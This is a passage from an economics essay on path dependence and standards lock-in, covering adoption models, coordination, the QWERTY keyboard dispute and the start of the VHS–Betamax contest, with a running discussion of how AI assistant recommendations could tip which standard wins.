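| 4 | 98% or 2% | 74% | 16% |

In the last column of the table, the adviser has followers who take A regardless of its popularity, instead of making everyone slightly more favourable to A. At b = 3, followers must make up about 9 percent of adopters to rule out a win for B, and they raise A's chance with the next adopter at an even split only to about 54.5 percent. They are more effective than a general lean because they still take A when B is far ahead. If A's share is 7 percent, the general lean raises its chance with the next adopter by only about 3 percentage points, while the followers raise it by about 8.

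As in Arthur's walk, both kinds of advice matter less when popularity matters more. Below b = 2, there is only one resting share, so the advice moves that share rather than deciding between two outcomes.

Even after advice removes B's resting share, A can be slow to win back a market it has lost. Suppose b is 3 and A has settled at 7 percent when an adviser begins to steer 20 percent of new adopters to it. Franchini's equation for the path of the share implies that the market would have to grow about seventyfold before A reached half. If the adviser steered only 12 percent, it would have to grow more than 80,000-fold. Recovery is slow because people in the urn model choose only once, so every past adopter of B continues to count. The advice has far more effect if it starts while few people have chosen.

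### When a narrow lead matters

With a logistic curve, a share of 51 percent has almost the same influence as one of 49 percent. But people may treat the leader differently however small its lead, perhaps because they follow a simple rule such as "take the more popular one", or because a website lists the leader first. An option's probability of being picked would then jump as its share passes 50 percent. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call this jump the marginal majority effect, or M.

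Gelastopoulos and colleagues measure the difference in inherent appeal, d, as the gap between the two options' probabilities of being chosen when both are equally popular. If 55 percent of people would take A at an even split and 45 percent would take B, d is 0.1 and B is the less appealing option. They use "lock-in" for any stable majority for the less appealing option, even a narrow one. They call a market lock-in-prone if lock-in has a positive probability and self-correcting if it has none.

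Their first theorem assumes that B's influence curve never falls as B's popularity rises, stays strictly between 0 and 1, and meets the diagonal a finite number of times, crossing it each time. Under these assumptions, the market is lock-in-prone if and only if the curve enters the lock-in region, where B has more than half the market and the next adopter's probability of choosing B is higher than B's market share.

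The curve is below 1, so it is below the diagonal when B's share is 100 percent. If it is above the diagonal anywhere between 50 and 100 percent, it has to cross back down, and that crossing is a stable resting share at which B has a majority. If it is below the diagonal throughout that range, any majority for B eventually disappears.

The second theorem is simpler to apply: if M is greater than d, the market is lock-in-prone. At an even split, B's probability is (1 − d)/2. Half of the jump lies on each side of this value, so as soon as B has a tiny majority, its probability is

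(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 0.5 + (M − d)/2

which is above 50 percent exactly when M is greater than d. Suppose that d is 0.1 and M is 0.2. The next adopter takes B with probability 45 percent at a tie, 35 percent when B is just behind and 55 percent when it is just ahead. If B gets ahead early, it can settle with a majority of at least 55 percent, although people would choose A if the two were equally popular.

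Probabilities can't be negative, so M and d can't add up to more than 1. Lock-in is therefore possible whenever M is above 0.5, however unequal the options are, and M can't exceed d when d is above 0.5. The condition M > d is sufficient but not necessary, since a smooth curve has no jump and can still enter the lock-in region further to the right. In a logistic example with d = 0.2, where people choose A over B by 60 to 40 at an even split, the curve enters that region when b is more than about 3, as in the table. In data from three sets of experiments, though, Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that lock-in was rare unless M was greater than d.

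A third theorem gives a minimum probability of lock-in when M is greater than d:

probability of lock-in ≥ 2(M − d)(1 − d) / ((1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M)

With M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the less appealing option wins a lasting majority at least 13 percent of the time. The true figure may be much higher. When the options are equally appealing and people treat them symmetrically, each wins half the time, but the formula with M = 0.2 guarantees only 25 percent.

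M > d is an exact test in a simple model that Mori and Hisakado describe, where some people decide for themselves and the rest take whichever option is ahead. If 60 percent of the independent people prefer A, B can hold a majority only if more than one person in six takes the leading option. M > d gives the same threshold because the influence curve is flat on each side of the halfway mark, so it can enter the lock-in region only at the jump.

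Advice can affect either side of the inequality. An assistant that always recommends A increases d. Suppose the options are equally appealing, the curve is again flat on each side of the jump, and M is 0.1. If more than about 9 percent of adopters always follow the assistant, B can no longer keep a majority.

An assistant that recommends whichever option is currently more popular increases M instead. Suppose 10 percent of adopters follow its advice, while the rest ignore popularity and prefer A by 52 to 48. Without the assistant, B would end up with 48 percent. With the assistant, B can keep about 53 percent if it gets ahead early. Such an assistant is not biased toward either product, but it could make a planted lead for the less appealing one permanent.

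## Standards as coordination problems: expectations, switching and unknown merit

Adopters in Arthur's walk and in the urn models respond only to what earlier people chose. But someone who picks a file format or a phone system will use it for years, so they care more about what others will be using during that time. This makes choosing a standard a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Advice can then matter by changing those expectations, even if it contains no information about the products.

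### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a market of this kind. Customers first form an expectation of how many people will use each firm's product. The firms then decide how much to sell, taking those expectations as given, and customers compare prices and buy. The model doesn't explain where the expectations come from, but it requires them to turn out correct. The price a firm can charge is

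price = A + v − z

where A is what the keenest customer would pay for a product with no other users, v is the extra value of the network that customers expect the firm to have, and z is the total number of units that all firms sell. If production costs nothing, a firm makes the most profit when the number of units it sells equals its price.

Suppose that two firms sell incompatible products. Without a network, the most anyone would pay for either product is $10, and each extra thousand sales by either firm lowers the price both can charge by $1. A network of 7,000 users is worth $11 to each user, and a network of 12,000 is worth $14. If everybody expects each firm to have 7,000 customers, each charges 10 + 11 − 14 = $7 and sells 7,000. If everybody expects the first firm to have 12,000 customers and the second none, the first charges 10 + 14 − 12 = $12 and sells 12,000. The second sells nothing,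 because it would have to pay people $2 to take its product. If everybody expects the reverse, the second firm gets the whole market.

An adviser who told everyone that the first firm would win would therefore be right, as would one who told everyone that the second firm would win. Customers as a group gain $98,000 when the firms share this market and $72,000 when one firm has it all.

Compatibility removes the adviser's influence. Katz and Shapiro show that when all the products work together, the only possible outcome is that the firms share the market equally. But they find that firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. A firm that AI advice had put ahead would have the same motive to oppose it.

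In older markets, people often base their expectations on history. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. A new product has little history, so a widely consulted assistant could supply the shared expectations instead.

Expectations also change Arthur's random walk. An S adopter, who prefers B, may see A leading by 15, expect the lead to grow, and choose A before the lead reaches 20. Arthur noted that such expectations can strengthen lock-in. They bring the barriers closer together, which leaves advice less time to work. However, adopters who knew about the advice would also expect it to help A. S adopters would then choose A at a smaller lead, and R adopters, who prefer A, would keep choosing it until B had a larger lead. If A's barrier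 were at 15 and B's at 25, advice followed by 2 percent of adopters would give A a 79 percent chance of winning, compared with 69 percent if both barriers were at 20.

### Excess inertia

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in a 1985 article whether an industry could stay with an old standard when every firm in it preferred a new one. If the firms know each other's preferences, it can't. The last firm to decide would follow the others, so the firm before it can safely switch, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. If each firm knows only its own preferences, the industry can stay with the old standard, an outcome Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

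Suppose that two companies share an old standard and each has two chances to switch to a new one. A company gains m points by switching, whether or not the other does, and each loses 5 if they end up on different standards. Each knows its own m, but only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A company with m above −5 would rather follow than stay on the old standard alone, so a company that leads by switching at the first chance has a 75 percent chance that the other will switch too. Leading is therefore worth m − 1.25 on average. Waiting is worth m if the other company leads and nothing if it doesn't.

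A company does better by leading than by waiting only when m is above about 2.1. If both companies would gain 1 point from a joint switch, each waits for the other and neither moves. Farrell and Saloner found that letting firms discuss their intentions beforehand can eliminate this kind of inertia but makes inertia worse when their preferences conflict.

### Advice as a coordinating signal

Now suppose an adviser tells both companies to switch on 1 March, and each knows the other has heard the same thing. A company that would gain 1 point from a joint switch should go ahead if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to do so. Naming a date is enough, even if the adviser knows nothing about either standard, because once each company expects the other to follow the advice, its best choice is to follow it too. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people coordinate without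 agreeing beforehand, called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

An AI assistant answers each person privately, so its advice can coordinate people only if they have reason to think others are getting the same answer. Suppose an assistant recommends standard A nine times in ten, half of users follow its advice, and the rest split evenly between A and B. A's expected share is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent. If sharing a standard with everybody is worth 10 points, A's network is worth 7 and B's is worth 3, so people who would otherwise prefer B by up to 4 points should take A. Those who know the assistant leans toward A should do so even if it recommended B to them.

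In Arthur's walk, 2 percent of people followed the adviser regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen. In a coordination problem, people follow the advice out of self-interest, and each person who does so gives the rest a stronger reason to follow it too. The advice could therefore have a far larger effect than the number of its first followers would suggest.

The same mechanism can get people out of a poor standard. Suppose everyone uses an old standard, and a new one is worth 1.5 times as much for the same number of users. Switching is worthwhile if more than 40 percent of the others switch at the same time. If people expect 30 percent to follow an announcement, nobody should switch, but if they expect 50 percent to follow it, everybody should. A switching cost equal to half the full value of the old standard raises the threshold to 60 percent, so lowering that cost, for example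 with AI tools, would make it easier to switch together. Advice after lock-in achieves almost nothing in Arthur's model, but each adopter in that model chooses once and alone. Sweden's change of driving side worked because parliament set a date that everyone knew and gave it the force of law.

Some economists conclude that such coordination makes lock-in a minor problem. In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber argues that consumers can coordinate their choices and that this eliminates lock-in. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argue that foresight, combined with communication and active promotion, usually prevents inefficient outcomes.

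People who coordinate on one standard may not end up with the better one. *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, by Auriol and Benaim, models adopters who fear incompatibility, as people do with traffic signs or electrical fittings. In the model, a single standard always emerges, but if the alternatives are fairly similar, it is sometimes the inferior one. Advice can also decide the outcome most easily when the options are close, since the 4-point advantage in the example above can outweigh only a modest difference in merit.

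### Rare deviations and the very long run

People who pay for software by the month can regularly reconsider their choice. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied what happens when people usually choose the best response to what others are doing but occasionally do something else, by mistake or as an experiment. If enough people deviate at once, the best response changes and the whole population moves to another convention. In the very long run, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes the most deviations to leave, which economists call stochastically stable.

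*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates this with a game that has two standards. Two people get 8 points each if both use standard 1 and 6 each if both use standard 2. If they differ, the user of standard 1 gets nothing and the user of standard 2 gets 4. Standard 2 is safer, and it becomes the better choice once more than 40 percent of the others use it. In a population of 100 where everyone deals with everyone else, the population can move from standard 1 to standard 2 if 40 people deviate at once, while the reverse move takes 61. If each person deviates with probability 1 percent, the reverse move is rarer by a factor of about 10^42. In the long run, people therefore use the safer standard, although all of them would be better off with the other.

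Bergin and Lipman object that people may not deviate at the same rate in every situation. Users of standard 1 already get the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment. Suppose they deviate with probability 1 in 10,000, while users of standard 2 still deviate with probability 1 in 100. Then 40 deviations from standard 1 are far less likely than 61 from standard 2, and standard 1 prevails in the long run.

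A strict equilibrium is a convention in which each person's choice is the only best response to the others' choices. Bergin and Lipman prove that if deviation rates can vary freely between situations, then for any strict equilibrium, some choice of small rates will select it. Stochastic stability therefore depends on assumptions about who experiments and when. Bergin and Lipman also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which people stop experimenting in situations they have been in many times, so a population's early history can decide its long-run convention.

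The theorem requires some deviation rates to shrink towards zero faster than others. Multiplying one rate by a fixed number doesn't change which conventions survive, so an assistant that made people twice as likely to try A would alter the long-run prediction only if A and B were otherwise tied. In a tie, the effect can be very large. Suppose that 100 users share one of two equally good standards, and 50 simultaneous deviations are needed to flip from either to the other. If deviations towards A are twice as likely as deviations towards B, a flip to A is about 2^50 (roughly a quadrillion) times as likely as a flip to B.

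Either flip may take too long to matter. If people choose once a day and users of B try A 2 percent of the time, the average wait for a flip to A is more than 10^53 years. At 20 percent, it is about 130 million years. In a team of ten where five deviations are enough to cause a flip, the 20 percent rate would produce one about once a month. Over practical periods, the starting convention matters far more than the stochastically stable one, except in small groups.

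The economist Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait is shorter because people mostly deal with a few others. If Bergin and Lipman's 100 people form a ring and each deals only with their two neighbours, someone with one neighbour on standard 2 is better off using it too. When two adjacent people deviate to standard 2 together, each gives the other a reason to stay on it, their neighbours join them, and the whole ring switches within about 50 rounds. With a deviation rate of 1 percent, such a pair appears about once every 100 rounds.

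This kind of spread requires one standard to be the better response when a person's neighbours are divided. If two standards are equally good, a person between an A user and a B user has no reason to prefer either, so an adviser's recommendation could decide the choice. If everyone in that position followed advice to take A, A would spread around the ring as quickly as a safer standard would.

The long waits also assume that people deviate independently. An assistant can prompt many people to deviate at once, for example when an update changes its usual recommendation. If it suggested A to all 100 users of B, and each had a 60 percent chance of trying it, the probability that at least 50 would do so is 98 percent. If each had a 40 percent chance, the probability would be about 3 percent. If enough people trusted a shared source of advice, it could cause a switch in a day that independent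 experiments would almost never produce.

### When nobody knows which option is better

The discussion so far has assumed that adopters know what each option is worth. With a new technology they often don't, and they find out mainly by using it. Robin Cowan's 1991 article *Tortoises and Hares* deals with this case, in which adopters experiment too little because what a trial reveals mostly benefits later adopters.

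Suppose A is worth 10 points to the next adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B is untested, with a 40 percent chance of being worth 14 and a 60 percent chance of being worth 6. Its expected value is 9.2, so everyone chooses A and nobody learns what B is worth. A single trial of B would leave the tester 0.8 points worse off on average. If B turned out to be worth 14 and improved with use as A does, each later adopter would gain 4 points, so the expected benefit of the trial to the next 100 adopters is 160 points. After 40 adoptions A is also worth 14, and even learning that B is worth 14 would give the next adopter no reason to choose it over A.

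Early trials can also mislead. If a trial makes a technology look better than it is, more people use it and discover the error, but if the trial makes it look worse, people stop using it and the error survives. This is one reason central control doesn't solve the problem. The thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse* models an authority that decides every adoption. The authority does better than the market on average because it considers what later users can learn from each trial, but the inferior technology can still win. With increasing returns, the authority eventually uses only one technology.

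Sharing one adviser can reduce exploration further. Suppose each adopter independently has a 10 percent chance of overrating B enough to try it. The chance that at least one of the first 40 tries B is then over 98 percent. If all 40 instead follow one assistant whose judgment is no better than theirs, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody tries B. An assistant that collected the results of earlier adoptions would have better judgment, but only about options that somebody had tried.

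### Narrow windows and varied advice

Paul David argued in a 1987 paper on standards that governments can easily influence the choice only during a short period before one option becomes established. He called officials "blind giants" because that is also when they know least about which option is best. Puffert notes that David thought lock-in was sometimes interesting precisely because it could happen before anyone knew how much benefit each path would bring. Choosing a standard also creates "angry orphans", the users of the losing options. David suggested that officials should try to prevent any option from becoming entrenched while they learn more.

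An assistant's developer is in a similar position, and could delay lock-in by having the assistant recommend whichever option is behind. Splitting its recommendations evenly would not work, because Arthur's random walk would stay fair. With barriers at 20, if 2 percent of adopters followed advice to choose the trailing option, lock-in would take about 530 adopters on average instead of 400, and if 10 percent did, about 2,500. In the meantime, people would learn more about both options.

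When early users are split between options, some get one that looks worse on present evidence, and all lose some compatibility. If a network's value to each user is proportional to its size, moving a fraction m of users to a second, incompatible network destroys a fraction 2m(1 − m) of the total value. Moving 5 percent of users destroys about 9.5 percent of the value, and an even split destroys half. Moving 0.5 percent destroys only about 1 percent, and in a market of 1,000 people that still provides five testers. Testing whether an option works therefore sacrifices much less value than keeping it in contention as a standard.

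Cowan and Foray (1995), in *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, describe how the benefits of variety and standardisation change over the life of a technology. At first, trying many variants shows which approaches are promising. Later, concentrating on one variant helps people learn how to make it work well, lowers production costs and brings network benefits. Standardising too early may spread an inferior technology and leave other variants unexplored, along with any advances that would have built on them. Standardising too late leaves more people with products that will not become the standard. They suggest that a policy of diversity, which must eventually end, should favour substantially different options, since losing one of two near-identical designs does little harm. They also note that computer simulation lets engineers compare many designs without building them all,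 so fewer early users would have to test them.

This implies different advice at different stages. While the merits are unknown and few people have chosen, an assistant could send a small number of willing users to the less-tested options and collect the results. Once the evidence favours one option, or shows that several are about equally good, recommending the same one to everybody helps them coordinate. The changeover is hard to time because the assistant's own recommendations affect how popular each option looks. Varied advice also conflicts with most people's wish to be told the best option for them. Telling testers about the risk would be fairer, but fewer would volunteer, and those who did would need compensation if their option lost.

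## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over inefficient standards

A model can show that an early push could select a standard, but evidence is needed to show that this has happened. The case economists argue about most is the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row. In 1985, David argued that QWERTY won because of early accidents and then shut out a better rival. Economists have since disputed much of that account, including whether the rival was better.

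### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see it print. If two bars clashed and one stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist could see this only by raising the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, moving the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the clashes. In March 1873 his partner, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last changes to the layout.

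The machine cost $125 and sold badly at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars and so could not jam in the same way. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a layout called the "Ideal", which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row. Those ten letters are enough to spell more than 70 percent of English words.

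In David's account, touch typing decided the contest. A touch typist memorises the positions of the keys, so the skill works on only one layout. When the method appeared in the late 1880s, schools and manuals taught it first for QWERTY. Employers bought the typewriters but had to hire people who could already use them, so they had a reason to choose the layout most applicants knew, which gave beginners a stronger reason to learn it. Employers had little reason to teach a different layout, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

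Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY, by then known as "the Universal", as an alternative to the Ideal layout. They did so because changing the keys had become cheap for them, while retraining was expensive for typists.

Remington's early sales gave QWERTY something like a planted lead, while typing instruction worked more like consistent advice. Every school or manual that taught touch typing on a Remington steered all its pupils toward QWERTY while the choice of layout was still open. In Arthur's random walk with barriers at 20, an option wins 98 percent of the time if 10 percent of adopters take it on advice. Nobody has measured how many typists simply learned the layout their teacher used, but a small share could have been enough to decide the outcome.

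Unlike the advisers in that example, schools also had a reason to teach the layout that offices already used, because they wanted their pupils to find jobs. Some of their influence would therefore have favoured whichever layout was ahead, while some would have favoured QWERTY regardless of its market share.

### Was there a better keyboard?

August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1936 that was meant to make touch typing faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that were true, employers had been wasting money for decades by staying with QWERTY.

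Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy study was especially weak. According to Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Dvorak conducted and wrote it himself while serving as a lieutenant commander, and he stood to earn licence fees if his layout succeeded. The study also compared two dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress differently. It used the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but averaged the other group's speeds over the first four and last four days, which hid some of that group's improvement.

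The US government later commissioned a trial with 20 typists, and Earl Strong published the results in 1956. Typists on the Dvorak layout were less accurate than those on QWERTY. Strong advised against adopting Dvorak, and the government seems to have dropped the idea. The sample was small, but Galbraith and Kay consider the trial carefully controlled.

Liebowitz and Margolis also cited three ergonomic studies, which put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, and concluded that Dvorak had no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replied that a margin of that size should be enough to win in ordinary competition, unless something blocks it. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10 percent from the ergonomist Donald Norman.

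Whether a gain of this size justifies switching depends on who is choosing. If retraining takes 100 hours and raises speed by 5 percent, a typist would need 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. That is about a year of full-time typing, or eight years at an hour each working day. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and would benefit from the start, but only if employers had the right machines. Trained typists may therefore be right to stay with QWERTY even if a population starting from scratch would do better with Dvorak.

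### The question of who taught the typists

Popular accounts often credit QWERTY's victory to a single typing contest, held in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, using a Remington, beat Louis Traub, who ran the typewriting department of a shorthand school and used a rival machine called the Caligraph. According to the book Shift Happens, each contestant put up $250, typed from dictation for 45 minutes and then copied handwriting for another 45. According to an account quoted by Yasuoka, who studies the history of keyboards, Traub typed with four fingers, while McGurrin used all ten and did not look at the keys.

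Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists using other layouts won other well-known contests, so they doubted that this one had much effect. Puffert answers that David had made a more modest claim, that the contest mainly helped to show that touch typing worked, at a time when schools taught it only for QWERTY. Touch typing did need a demonstration. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay cites an 1887 trade journal editorial which still argued that two fingers of each hand gave the best speed.

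Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that typewriter makers competed hard and could have trained typists themselves when they sold machines to a new office, so a maker with a better layout would not have needed typing schools. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that makers trained typists in the years when QWERTY became dominant, and that they never addressed David's claim about instruction by schools and manuals.

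Records from the late 1880s and 1890s could settle much of this. Prospectuses and manuals would show which layouts schools taught and when, and typewriter makers' accounts would show how many typists the makers trained. If the schools in a city adopted QWERTY before most of its offices did, their teaching could have created the layout's lead, but if they adopted it afterwards, they were mostly following that lead.

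### Would QWERTY win again?

Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* restates his 2013 *Research Policy* argument that QWERTY would beat Dvorak every time if history were rerun, because it suited the early Remington so well. The typebars in that machine hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. There were only enough numbers and punctuation marks to separate some of the 26 letters. Kay found that the letters left side by side, such as F and V, rarely occur together in English.

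He tested this by counting how often each layout, if fitted to an 1896 Remington, would have used neighbouring type bars in succession to type Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

| Layout | Uses of neighbouring bars in succession | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

The foreign versions of the keyboard follow the same pattern. A and Z are neighbours on the English keyboard. They rarely occur together in English, but they do in Italian words such as *piazza*, and the Italian layout swaps Z with W, which Italian hardly uses. Kay concludes that the designers understood the principle and applied it to each language. He had earlier calculated that the chance of all seven letters of "typewriter" falling in the top row at random is about 1 in 5,000, which also points to deliberate design.

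Galbraith and Kay went through some 600 letters and other papers and found that Sholes wanted typists to work quickly. In 1877, for example, he worked out that typing 60 words a minute leaves a sixth of a second for each letter, and worried that a machine could easily lose part of that time. Journalists have often claimed instead that he wanted to slow typists down, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes several of them.

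In his reply to Kay in the same journal, Arthur remarked that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. The economist Paul Krugman, for instance, had written that "in the world of QWERTY one cannot trust markets to get it right". Defenders and critics of markets therefore have a reason to care about the layout's merits that has little to do with typing.

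Kay's counts are good evidence that QWERTY suited the Remington, but they don't show that it would win every rerun. Dvorak's layout did not exist in the 1890s. QWERTY's rivals then included the Ideal layout, used on machines with no typebars, where neighbouring letters could not jam. A rerun would be a competition between two kinds of machine, and we can't predict from the counts which would sell better. The Remington also didn't require exactly this layout. Galbraith and Kay found that swapping J and V, for example, would still have kept common letter pairs apart, so a rerun might have produced a slightly different keyboard.

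The advantage was also temporary. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter that struck the front of the paper, so typists could see what they were typing. Its typebars were arranged differently, and Dvorak's layout would have jammed less on them than QWERTY. Kay agrees that Underwood used QWERTY because it was already locked in, and that jamming troubled typists throughout the twentieth century. He explains why the layout succeeded at first, but relies on increasing returns to explain why it lasted.

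Kay takes the careful design as proof that QWERTY was no accident. David (1999) had already used the word differently in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* He counts an event as a historical accident, even if it was deliberate and predictable, so long as the people responsible gave little weight to the consequences that matter to us now. QWERTY is an accident in this sense because Sholes designed it to prevent jams in a machine that manufacturers stopped making by about 1915, yet it still determines how people type on computers.

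### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims, which they call degrees of path dependence.

| Degree | What it claims | What it would mean for QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice is costly to leave, but it was as good as any other | QWERTY is about as good as its rivals |
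| Second | The choice turned out to be worse, but nobody could have known at the time | A better layout came to light only after QWERTY had won |
| Third | The choice was worse, and people had the knowledge and the means to do better | Retraining would pay for itself in ten days, yet employers don't do it |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. Only the third conflicts with standard economics, because it involves a remediable error, meaning one that people could feasibly have avoided or could still correct. They read David as making a third-degree claim when he repeated the Navy's ten-day figure.

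Their case that remediable errors are unlikely to last has the following steps.

1. Foresight: if one option would be better for everybody in the long run, somebody will notice.
2. Coordination: people who would gain from the better option can communicate, make contracts or otherwise choose it together.
3. Ownership: whoever owns the better option, or can acquire it, can profit by promoting it.
4. An inferior option can therefore last only if changing it would cost more than it is worth, in which case keeping it is the efficient choice.

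Arthur's example in which everyone has the same tastes shows how a technology's owner could get it adopted. Technology A is worth 10 at first, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3 with each adoption. Without intervention, everybody takes A. A company that owned B could sell it to the first adopter at 6 points below cost, to the second at 5.7 below, and so on. The discounts for the first 20 adopters would total 63 points. After that, B's value would rise above A's, and the company could charge a rising price above cost. It would recover its losses by the 41st adopter and profit from any later sales.

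The plan depends on the company knowing how fast B will improve, and on investors believing it. Puffert replies that this knowledge is usually missing in the cases that supporters of path dependence cite. He notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow described Arthur's models as applying when people have limited information. A might win because everyone wrongly expects it to remain the better option. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that second-degree path dependence and see no inefficiency in it, but the outcome could still be much worse than the result of a different sequence of events.

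An error can be avoidable even when no one yet knows which technology is better. Liebowitz and Margolis treat Cowan's model of technologies of unknown merit as third-degree path dependence, because a planner could do better by running more trials.

The other steps are also doubtful for typewriters. Schools, employers, manufacturers and people who had not yet decided to become typists would all have had to coordinate. As for ownership, Sholes's patent included a drawing of the QWERTY layout but claimed only the machinery. Dvorak owned his layout and promoted it energetically, and the Navy ordered several thousand machines before the Treasury blocked the purchase. His failure may mean that the gain was small, or that an inventor finds it hard to charge for a benefit that typists carry from job to job.

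David's broader objection is that the argument is circular. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David answered that this test assumes markets would already have corrected any failure. Once a standard is in place, switching may be unprofitable for every firm even though society would have been better off starting with a different one. He also argued that economists have no reason to presume that a market with increasing returns produced a good standard, so those who say it did should have to prove it.

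David's claim was always about more than efficiency. He argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Early events can decide which of two equally good standards people use. Puffert adds that the choice may matter greatly to the companies that win or lose. He accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching keyboards would cost more than it is worth. He finds modest support for David's central claim that history has mattered, but leaves open whether QWERTY's early rise was path dependent, because that depends largely on who taught the typists.

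Advice from a single assistant would make coordination much easier than it was for typists. If the developer knew that its assistant was steering people towards the worse of two new standards, it could change the recommendation while the choice was still open. Failing to do so would closely fit the definition of third-degree path dependence. If nobody yet knew which standard was better, settling on the worse one would usually be second-degree, and the developer could avoid it only by helping people find out sooner.

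### What one case can show

QWERTY won only once, which is weak evidence of why it won. If its merits guaranteed victory over a single rival, its chance of winning was 100 percent, only twice the 50 percent chance it would have had if luck decided an even contest. The win is even weaker evidence of the effect of advice, because a push that raised QWERTY's chance from 50 to 69 percent would make the win only about 1.4 times as likely. Historians cannot rerun the contest as experimenters can. Ten wins in ten independent contests would be much stronger evidence, because that result is about a thousand times as likely if the favoured option always wins as it is if luck decides.

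A single case can still show whether each step of a proposed mechanism took place. David's 1999 paper sets two requirements for path dependence. Several outcomes must have been possible, each of which would have lasted, and the one that occurred must have come about for reasons unconnected with its later consequences. The history of the typewriter meets the second requirement fairly well, because the layout outlasted its original purpose. It partly meets the first, because other layouts sold commercially, though nobody can be sure they would have lasted. It does not establish that schools and manuals were decisive, because in the English-speaking market both the teaching and the layout's fit with the Remington favoured QWERTY.

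Separating those influences would require a market where they favoured different layouts, and the Spanish-speaking market comes closest. In a Spanish novel that Kay searched, the pairs of neighbouring letters that distinguish QWERTY from the other versions occur 1,330 times, the Italian version's pairs once, and the French version's never. Either of those layouts would have jammed much less, yet Spanish-speaking countries adopted QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that manufacturers did not think the market worth a special design, and that American exporters then won it with the keyboard they already made. If so, what sellers supplied mattered more than which layout fitted the language. But this is one case, and it was not an independent contest, because the Spanish keyboard came from the same American industry.

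## Videocassettes, railway gauge and reactors: who gave the early push

Surviving accounts don't show whether typing schools created QWERTY's lead or followed it. Historians know more about who gave the early push in the cases of home video recorders, railway gauge and nuclear reactors, so they can judge whether the push was a single event or a steady influence, how close the rivals were in merit, and what might have happened without the push.

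### How VHS overtook Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in Japan in spring 1975, for 229,800 yen (about $800). The much smaller Victor Company of Japan, or JVC, followed with VHS in October 1976. The two formats were incompatible, but both descended from a recorder that Sony had designed for schools and other institutions, and their cost and performance were similar. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives manufacturers' annual production figures.

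| Year | Beta machines | VHS machines | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% |
| 1987 | 669,000 | 39,767,000 | 2% |

At the end of 1977, Beta had a cumulative lead of 170,000 machines. That lead was too small to last, because more than 98 percent of the machines produced by 1984 were made after 1977.

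Cusumano and colleagues trace the reversal to deals the companies made between 1974 and 1977. Sony began preparing its factory before asking other companies to adopt Beta, so changing the design to suit them would have been expensive. It also refused to build machines for others to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony turned it down, saying the Betamax was not yet perfected. Sony still hoped to win over Matsushita, its strongest rival and JVC's parent company.

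JVC approached possible partners before its design was final and let them help shape it. It also supplied finished machines to companies that couldn't yet make their own. By the end of 1976 it had the support of Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and Matsushita. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry favoured Sony, which already had a product on the market, and suggested that JVC adopt Beta. JVC went ahead with VHS.

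These partners mattered because they already sold televisions to the people who would buy video recorders. In 1976, the companies that backed VHS sold nearly 60 percent of colour televisions in Japan, against 37 percent for Beta's backers. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

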